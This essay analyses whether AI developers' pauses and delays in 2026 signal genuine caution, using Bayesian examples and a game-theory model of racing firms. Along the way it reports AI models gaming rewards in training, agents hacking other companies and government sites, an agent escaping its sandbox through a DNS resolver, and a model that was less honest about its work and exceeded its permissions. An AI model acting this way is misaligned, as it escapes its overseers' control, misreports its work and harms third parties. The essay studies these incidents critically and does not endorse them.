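A developer loses time when it pauses a training run or holds back a finished model, but not when it signs a pledge. A delay is still a noisy signal of caution, because careless developers also delay and careful ones often have no need to. Suppose careful developers delay 60 percent of their models over safety concerns, and careless ones 30 percent. If 100 developers of each kind had one model each, 90 would delay, and 60 of those would be careful. An observer who thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should therefore raise the chance that it is careful from 50 to 67 percent after a delay. An observer who started at 20 percent would reach only 33 percent.

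Delays also have causes unrelated to caution. A product may not be ready, chips may be scarce, an official may order a halt, or the company may want the publicity. If such causes delay 40 percent of models from careful and careless developers alike, careful developers delay 76 percent of the time and careless ones 58 percent. The table compares this case with others, each starting from even odds.

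| What the observer sees | Careful developers that do this | Careless developers that do this | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay, with no other possible cause | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| A delay, when other causes hold up 40% of models | 76% | 58% | 57% |
| A pause after an incident that would alarm any company | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| No pause after such an incident | 5% | 20% | 20% |
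| A delay of 12 weeks or more without an incident | 20% | 2% | 91% |

These percentages are invented, because too few developers are known to be cautious or careless for anyone to measure real ones, but the pattern is probably right. A pause after an alarming incident is weak evidence of caution, because even a careless company wants to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers. Carrying on after such an incident would be stronger evidence, in that case of carelessness. A long voluntary delay is the best evidence of caution, because few careless developers would accept one.

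Several delays by one company may share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence of caution than the same number of independent delays. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a developer is careful. Three independent delays, each twice as likely from a careful developer as from a careless one, would raise those odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. If a single hacking incident caused all three, the second and third would add little to what the observer learned from the first.

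Outsiders also have to take the length of a delay on trust, since usually only the company knows its original schedule.

### Training delays and release delays

A developer can delay any step in training or releasing a new model. The model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The company's own staff may use the finished model for a while before customers can.

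A release delay costs the company sales at once and is visible to customers, but the company can keep training the next model. A training delay leaves existing products on sale and may cost nothing until months later, when the next model is late. The two also address different dangers. Delaying a release prevents customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't stop a model from attacking other companies during its own training and testing, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

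Headlines often confuse delays in training with delays in release. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November 2026, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was delaying the model's public release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explained that the delay affected an unreleased generation of models and that the current ones remained on sale.

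The mistake was easy to make because the essay in which Dario Amodei announced the delay also mentioned release delays. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its employees' use of another model while it tested and strengthened its controls. The passage doesn't name the models or give dates, so outsiders can't tell how much either delay cost.

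### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019 by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI said at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

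When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, some researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and two students at Brown University built a model of the same size before OpenAI released its own. A careless developer could have done the same and lost little. OpenAI was not yet selling language models, so it gave up little or no revenue, and withholding GPT-2 made the company famous.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. By its own account, it decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out in March 2023.

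The strength of the delay as a signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait. In hindsight it seems to have lost a great deal, because ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world and Anthropic might have released a chatbot first. But few people in the summer of 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become, and a small research company without a finished product might have expected to lose little by waiting. Anthropic also explained its decision publicly only once the delay was ending, so few outsiders could have drawn any conclusion from it in 2022.

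Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude became the subject of a dispute in October 2023, when CSET published its brief on costly signals. The brief praised Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, and criticized the rush that followed ChatGPT. Helen Toner, one of its three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

The New York Times reported the following month that Sam Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. In an email to colleagues, he reportedly wrote that it was harmful to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. The board dismissed Altman on November 17 for what it called a lack of candor. He returned five days later, and Toner then left the board. She said in 2024 that Altman had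 lied to other directors to try to remove her after the paper appeared, and that the board had already been discussing his dismissal.

If the Times report is accurate, Altman thought that a comparison that favored Anthropic could affect how regulators treated OpenAI. He was also right that a director's criticism is unusually informative, since a director knows more than an outside academic and has less reason to praise a competitor. However, Toner's seat on OpenAI's board gave her no special knowledge of what Anthropic lost by delaying Claude or why it chose to do so.

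### Mythos Preview and the government's suspension

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it could find and exploit security flaws. By June 10, the public had a strong alternative in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold with safeguards against misuse. That day, Fortune (2026) quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick as saying that Fable 5 outperformed basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin."

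Keeping its best model off general sale for two months could have cost Anthropic a great deal. If the company was short of chips, it would have lost much less, because it could not have served many more customers anyway. The model's reputation for being dangerous may also have helped sell its successor.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other sacrifices from the same period. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's RL training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, for roughly a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its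 old work, and most had done so by early summer.

These measures took engineers away from products that would have earned money. But Anthropic also had selfish reasons for them. It had concluded that Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and even a careless company would want to protect its best model from theft. Cleaning up faulty training environments presumably also made the models more useful.

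Anthropic's models then went off sale for a different reason. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in the summer to comply with American export controls. The suspension is not evidence of Anthropic's caution, because a careless company would have had to comply too. This is true even though the suspension would have looked to customers much like an extreme form of restraint, and withdrawing a product already on sale probably costs more than postponing a new one.

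The suspension complicates later cases, because once a government has shown that it will take models off the market, a developer that expects an order loses little by delaying first. Axios reported that by August, OpenAI and Anthropic were also dealing with a federal review process that was officially voluntary but whose details were not public. Some of the delays that followed may have been less voluntary than they appeared.

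### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's delays in the second half of 2026 came close together:

- On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and shut them down. It paused some RL training for two weeks from late July.
- On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It slowed Astra's development.
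- On August 18, it disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold.
- On August 28, it restarted the large run.
- On September 3, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.
- On September 20, an agent under test escaped its restrictions. By September 25, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models again.
- On September 28, news emerged that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.
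- On November 17, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release, and it had ended by the time the public heard about it. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. It said that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the attack. That estimate doesn't cover the research OpenAI put off.

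Almost any company would have stopped some of its work after its agents hacked another business. Nolan notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, and its statement gave Astra's abilities as a second reason.

OpenAI was also acting partly on a promise. According to Forlini, its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain that Astra had reached that threshold. But even a careless developer would keep such a promise if breaking it in public would do more harm to the company than losing a few weeks' work, and OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

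Axios reported other possible motives for the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he was right, OpenAI may have lost less by pausing than by carrying on. Toner, who had praised Claude's delay three years earlier, saw this pause as a positive sign. She argued that developers needed to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay would be adequate.

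What OpenAI restarted first might be better evidence of its caution than the pause itself. OpenAI said it was giving priority to safety and alignment work as it moved projects to its new, more secure systems. A careless developer would have preferred to start with whatever led to a product soonest. An evaluator inside the company could check whether OpenAI did as it said, but the public can't.

The larger RL run was on hold somewhat longer, perhaps five weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run, which was for future versions of Astra, restarted after new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. This was ten days after OpenAI told the public it was waiting for more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning they behaved as intended.

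OpenAI published some results of its extra work on Astra. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to 56 percent of the time with its safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some of the improvement came from training changes that may have preceded the delay.

Astra's release delay was also short. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that on September 1 OpenAI declined to give a release date. The rollout began two days later, less than four weeks after the company said it was slowing down. According to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), OpenAI described Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, so by its own assessment it evidently had not fallen behind.

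The restrictions on the released model may have been more expensive. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Customers who find a model unreliable can switch to a competitor, so a careless developer would be tempted to loosen those checks. Unlike a pause, the restrictions also keep costing money for as long as they stay in place.

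### The second pause and the cancelled model

The security work done in August was not enough. On September 20, 23 days after the large RL run restarted, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll as saying that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Inference means running a model at all, so this pause was broader than the RL pause in the summer.

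Kahn reports that OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run more simulated attacks on its systems. These conditions are stricter than a fixed two weeks, because the company could not know in advance how long they would take to meet. But OpenAI itself decides when it has met them. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to its statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

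OpenAI announced conditions for restarting instead of a date. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later, so it had probably resumed work on its most capable models well before then. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the pause did not stop new products, since two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out the same week.

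Before this second pause, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents in which its agents had acted without permission, some of them affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. According to Condon, the pause came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behavior on American federal sites. A careless developer in that position might also have paused, simply to avoid lawsuits and new laws, so even an expensive pause would do little to distinguish a cautious developer from a careless one.

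The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra three days later is harder to explain as damage control. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and no outsider had caught it doing anything wrong. OpenAI's own tests had found that it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its permissions. Customers would eventually have discovered this, but a careless developer might still have released the model and fixed it afterwards.

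OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers who would have had a better Astra in October therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer. GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled its successor, stayed on sale throughout.

OpenAI did not cancel the whole 6.1 generation. Customers were already using GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares with the new Sol. The headline of AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision on Astra as a delay. That was nearly accurate for customers, who missed one version and got the next about a month late.

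A careless developer would have lost some money by copying this, but not much. It would have lost several weeks of sales to people who would buy GPT-6.1 Astra but not GPT-6 Astra, plus some of the money it had spent training the model. If it reused most of that training for the next version, the loss on training would be small too.

### Anthropic's pause in August

Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, then disclosed less than three weeks later that it had paused some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) set the two statements side by side. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the pause covered only part of the training.

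Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests that an outside organization had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In response, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier RL environments for several weeks while it built a system to detect models trying to escape. By August 31, both kinds of test and most of the RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

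Anthropic did not say what share of its total RL used these environments, so the loss could have been large or trivial. It could presumably have used the idle chips for other training. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about the time it disclosed the pause, so the pause did not visibly delay its products.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about its pause while it was happening. When OpenAI announced its own pause in August, press coverage treated Anthropic as the company that had decided not to stop. Anthropic could have disclosed its pause then but didn't, which makes publicity a less likely reason for pausing. Publicity may still have been a reason for disclosing the pause later, after OpenAI had received some praise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies now appeared to be competing to look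 more attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not case-by-case decisions. His complaint also applies to pauses as signals. If a company says in advance what will make it stop, observers can check whether it does. Otherwise, the company can always describe what it did as cautious.

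### Anthropic's postponed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights better against theft. The delay was unusual because, according to the passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident had caused it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up about half its lead.

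The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas. These employees improve the next model, so moving them slows the company down even after the training run starts. A careless developer would find that a significant sacrifice unless it moved the employees back once attention had faded.

A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes suggested an innocent explanation for the delay. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its time and chips for the later stages of training. It would then have had a natural gap before the next pretraining run, and could have called that gap a safety measure without giving anything up.

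A gap like that could destroy most of the signal if careless developers call it a safety delay. Suppose 30 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of careless ones would really postpone a run for safety, and 20 percent of each group have a natural gap. If careless developers with a gap always call it a safety delay and careful ones never do, careless developers announce safety delays 28 percent of the time, almost as often as careful ones. An announcement then raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50 percent to only 52 percent. That probability rises to 61 percent if fear of exposure stops half of the careless developers from making the false claim, and to 75 percent if none of them make it.

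Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that an employee would expose Anthropic if it were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. This is plausible if the company lied outright, because hundreds of people must know whether it was ready to start in November. But if it only exaggerated, and the run had been likely to slip by four weeks anyway, few employees would risk their jobs to say that only two of the six weeks were voluntary.

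The state of the competition may also have made the delay less of a sacrifice. RogerDearnaley, who otherwise defended Anthropic in the same discussion, pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that fall. He also thought Chinese developers had begun to fall behind. A developer whose rivals have just slowed down can wait a few weeks without losing much ground, even if it is careless.

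*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already completed a record stock market listing on November 19, which raised $81 billion. The announcement of the delay came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold those shares, although they rose that day. Anthropic may still have aimed the announcement at the new Congress, whose Democratic majority had made AI regulation a priority, and Amodei proposed legislation in the same essay. Anthropic says the delay showed its belief in the principles it wanted to become law, which could be true even if it also hoped to influence Congress.

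Nothing in the policy that Anthropic revised in February seems to have required this delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of the company's preferences than a promised pause would be, but the company can also end it whenever it likes. Amodei said that the delay might last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also repeated that he considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", so the delay shows that the company is willing to slow down somewhat, but not that it is willing to stop competing.

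### Which delays would have been expensive to copy

The table lists the main cases. The last column estimates what a careless developer in the same position would have lost by doing the same, after allowing for any trouble it would have avoided.

| Case | What stopped | How long | What happened next | Cost to a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, February 2019 | Release of the full model | Almost nine months | Full release in November 2019 | Very low |
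| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Release | Up to a year | Release in March 2023 | High in hindsight, probably low as expected in 2022 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | About two months until a comparable public model | Fable 5 on sale by June 10 | High, unless it lacked chips |
| US suspension of Anthropic's models, summer 2026 | Sales of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Access restored by late July | Not a signal, because the law required it |
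| OpenAI's first pause, July–August 2026 | RL on its newest models, plus a larger run | Two weeks, and about five for the larger run | Larger run restarted August 28 | Low |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Release | Less than four weeks after the slowdown became public | Rollout from September 3 | Low for the delay, higher for the lasting restrictions |
| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Riskier RL environments and hacking tests | Several weeks | Most work resumed by August 31 | Low |
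| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Training and running of its most capable models | Unclear | Restart date unclear | Low, because carrying on was also expensive |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release, cancelled | Seven weeks until the next Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | Low to moderate |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Start due in January 2027 | High if the run was ready, almost nothing if it was not |

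Only Mythos Preview and the postponed pretraining run seem costly given what the companies knew at the time. Whether they were costly depends on facts that Anthropic has not published: how many more customers it had the chips to serve with Mythos Preview, and whether the chips, data and software for the pretraining run were ready in November.

OpenAI has not made a comparable sacrifice without an incident or a bad test result to prompt it. That may be because it is less cautious, but it also had more incidents, which left it fewer chances to show that it would have stopped without one. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. The low cost in the table partly reflects how quickly OpenAI produced a replacement, and it may not have known in September that this would take only seven weeks.

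Observers could learn more about Anthropic's delay after January. If the run starts on the new date with no visible change in security, it becomes more likely that the delay was just a natural gap between training runs. If Anthropic postpones the run again because its safeguards are not ready, the further delay would be much harder for a careless developer to imitate, since a natural gap eventually ends. The METR team working inside the company might be able to settle this sooner by asking whether the run could have started in November, if Anthropic let it publish the answer.

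## What rivals learn from a pause

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why two developers that would both rather stop might carry on.

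A rival wants to know whether the other developer will stop if the rival does, which is a narrower question than a regulator's. Stopping together may save them both, but a developer that stops alone loses customers and the danger remains. A visible pause can help answer the rival's question because it shows that the other developer is willing to stop in at least some circumstances.

A pause does not necessarily show a rival that the developer is careful. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end. A developer with no concern for other people would therefore also pause to protect itself, so a pause can reassure a rival even if it gives a regulator no evidence of such concern.

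### Two developers and one disaster

In the model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may occur and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of a disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, rises with the level of the more advanced technology. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer occur, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have already built.

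A firm that continues for another month gains a certain percentage on all its future profits, but it also risks losing them. If the month adds 5 percent and carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, continuing is worthwhile. If the risk is 7 percent, it is not. The threshold in the model is the point at which two firms that are still level find these rates equal:

proportional gain in profit from scaling = hazard.

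The gain on the left assumes that the rival stays where it is, which flatters the case for continuing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at 30 percent a year, and taking market share from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percent. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year, so it equals the combined gain of 80 percent after about 3.5 years. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 years, because it would have little market share left to win. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leading technology always ends up between those two points.

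Competition pushes the technology further than a single firm would take it, but only up to a threshold beyond which scaling is not worth the risk, even against a competitor that has stopped. If one firm stops at this threshold, the other sees this and stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so stopping first is safe. Neither firm learns anything about the other's type from the stop, because each already knew that the other was rational.

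### Slow news and doubt

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random lag that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the lag is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, which could not happen if they saw each other's stops immediately. If the lag is short, both firms stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the threshold. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

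Finally, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm think that its rival may be a type that never stops, an idea they take from Kreps and Wilson's work on reputation. They simplify the rest of the model so that the firms have already reached the threshold and should both stop at once. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's profits in their numerical example rise at 50 percent a year with its own progress and fall at 25 percent a year with its rival's. Both firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. The hazard is constant at one disaster a year, so a race lasts a year on average.

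The table shows what each course of events is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit, when news of a stop takes an average of two years or one year to arrive.

| Course of events | Two-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| The firm and its rival both stop at once | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| The rival stops at once, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.45 | 6.88 |
| The firm stops at once, and its rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 | 4.68 |
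| Both race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| The firm stops at once, and its rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational, and expects a rational rival to stop today. With a two-year lag, stopping today is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 1.67, while racing until it learns that the rival has stopped is worth 1.60. So the firm stops, as does a rational rival that reasons the same way.

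The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational, which Fudenberg and Koh call trust. With the two-year lag, there are three zones:

- **Low trust, below about 9 percent.** Stopping is too likely to go unanswered, so both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes.
- **Intermediate trust, from 9 to 17 percent.** Two rational firms will stop at once if each expects the other to. If each expects the other to race, neither will go first, and racing forever is equally stable.
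- **High trust, above 17 percent.** Going first is now worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise wait for news. Two rational firms may still both hold out, but the chance that they race forever is at most 18 percent when trust is one in three, and at most 4 percent when it is one in two.

These trust levels are low because the example is so dangerous. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of it justifies a gamble. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the low-trust zone would be anything below 38 percent under the same formulas.

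Faster news can make matters worse. With a one-year lag and trust still at 10 percent, waiting for confirmation is now worth 1.75, more than the 1.67 from stopping today. A firm that waits gives up less because it will soon find out if its rival has stopped. Both firms reason this way, so stopping together is no longer stable. Neither firm will stop first, because that is worth only 1.13, compared with 1.18 from racing. Better monitoring has made racing certain, when the firms might otherwise have stopped.

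Even faster news reverses the effect. With a six-month lag, pausing first is worth 1.29, which is better than racing, because a rational rival will soon follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 59 percent, but a one-month lag lowers that limit to 25 percent. Somewhat better monitoring is therefore not always safer than poor monitoring, at least when trust is low. Embedded evaluators who reported a stop within weeks would avoid the problem in this example, though the dangerous range of lags depends on the payoffs.

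### Pauses that end

In *Racing to Ruin*, a stop is conclusive evidence of a developer's caution, because it is permanent and the type of developer that never stops cannot imitate it. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, and a developer determined to finish the race could have taken any of them. Rivals could therefore treat a pause as a sign that a developer was more likely to stop when it mattered, but not as proof.

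A small change may be enough, though. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a developer would stop for good if others did, which is in the example's low-trust zone. If such a developer is five times as likely to pause as one that would never stop, a pause raises the chance to 21 percent, which is in the high-trust zone. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the chance rises to 6 percent and stays in the low-trust zone. The zones are at best a rough guide to temporary pauses, since Fudenberg and Koh derived them for permanent ones.

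A developer that can resume after a pause takes less of a risk by going first, but its rival has less reason to think that the race is over. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the technology no longer holds in this case, because their argument for it assumes that stops are permanent. The threat of resuming can either keep a race going past the threshold or hold both firms to an earlier stop.

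Their September 2026 sequel, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets each firm change speed whenever it likes while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the leading technology is ahead of safety research. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival also slows down, the leader's choice is worth 0.370 times its starting rate of profit. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to speed up again, the choice is worth 0.340. Racing from the start would have been worth 0.345. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will eventually do the same.

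A trailing developer that keeps going while the leader pauses may still be willing to cooperate, since it would race until it caught up whether or not it was willing. The leader cannot tell which is true until they are level. If OpenAI is behind Anthropic and trains at full speed through December 2026, that would be weak evidence that it would never slow down.

The slower pace may depend on each firm finding out quickly that the other has sped up, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by making internal progress visible sooner. Faster detection does not backfire in this version, but here each firm knows the other's type.

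### Careful, dangerous or behind

A rival that sees a pause also has to work out why it happened. The developer may be careful, it may have built something dangerous, or it may be falling behind and presenting the delay as caution. A developer that wants others to slow down would like them to conclude only that it is careful.

A rival with a similar model may take news of a dangerous ability as a warning and test its own model more thoroughly. But a rival with a weaker model also learns that the ability is within reach, and a government may conclude that it needs the ability first. Anthropic's delay in November could be read as such news. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, points out that the delay came a day after reports that Anthropic would soon publish a way for its models to break encryption. Anthropic then published the paper and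 said it had no real-world consequences. 凤凰网's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese report on the delay, asked what Anthropic and OpenAI were actually worried about.

Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay, but a developer can have an alarmingly capable model without an incident. He also said Anthropic needed the time to protect its next model from theft, so a rival could reasonably infer that Anthropic expects the model to be well worth stealing.

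Even a rival that believes the warning may not slow down. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a danger that persists after everyone has stopped, for example because the existing models are hazardous. Since a firm cannot escape that danger, it compares its gain from scaling with how much further scaling would add to it. If the existing danger is high enough, the firm expects to lose everything soon and has little reason to protect its future. Suppose scaling raises profits by 50 percent a year and the hazard by 0.2 a year, and the firm discounts the future at 10 percent. If the current hazard is 0.1, the firm stops, because 0.2/(0.1 + 0.1) = 1, which is more than 0.5. If the current hazard is 0.9, it continues, because 0.2/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.2, which is less than 0.5.

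A pause that looks like weakness gives a competitor an opportunity. When Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff in September, OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A competitor could have concluded that OpenAI wanted everyone to slow down because it was about to run short of chips, and might have pressed ahead to win the customers OpenAI was turning away.

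Showing what its idle chips and reassigned staff are doing would help a careful developer avoid both misunderstandings. But the same information could help competitors, which is one more reason to let an evaluator confirm it privately. A pause that nobody hears about has no effect on rivals, and they apparently didn't know about Anthropic's partial pause in August until it was nearly over.

### Whether anyone followed in 2026

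No public case in 2026 clearly shows a developer slowing down because a rival had. The companies mostly said they could not slow down alone. When Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June, it conceded that a unilateral pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said in a petition that competitive pressure prevented any one company from holding back, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

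OpenAI and Anthropic each had reason enough to pause some work in the summer whatever the other did, because each had just discovered that its own models had broken into other people's computers. The pauses look like imitation because they overlapped, and Anthropic could have known about OpenAI's. Altman had already said in July that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios.

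A shared shock can make developers seem to follow one another to an observer who sees only their pauses. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an industry-wide alarm in any month. Each developer pauses 80 percent of the time when there is an alarm and 5 percent of the time when there is not, regardless of what its rivals do. It then pauses in 20 percent of all months, but in 65 percent of the months in which a given rival pauses.

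OpenAI's second pause is a harder case. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in early September, and Altman supported it within days. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift toward safety to have a cost but be worthwhile. OpenAI paused less than two weeks later, but one of its agents had escaped its restrictions in the meantime, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives this as the reason. Amodei's essay may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI had already stopped work once after an earlier incident, before he wrote it.

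Anthropic's delay in November is the best candidate for a response to a rival, since no incident prompted it and OpenAI had by then paused twice and cancelled a model. But OpenAI's lost time may have influenced Anthropic by reducing the competitive disadvantage of a delay, rather than by showing that OpenAI could be trusted to stop. Government pressure is another possible cause. By November, both companies faced a federal review process and an incoming Congress that was more interested in regulation. Altman had been talking to White House officials about the need to slow down since July, according to Axios. The Amodei essay mentions a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to some of Anthropic's.

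Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay proposing limits on how far superintelligent AI's abilities should exceed people's. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI may have planned the date without knowing about the delay. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, OpenAI also said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A proposal requires a developer to give up much less than a delay does, and five days later it was too early to say whether OpenAI would match Anthropic's delay.

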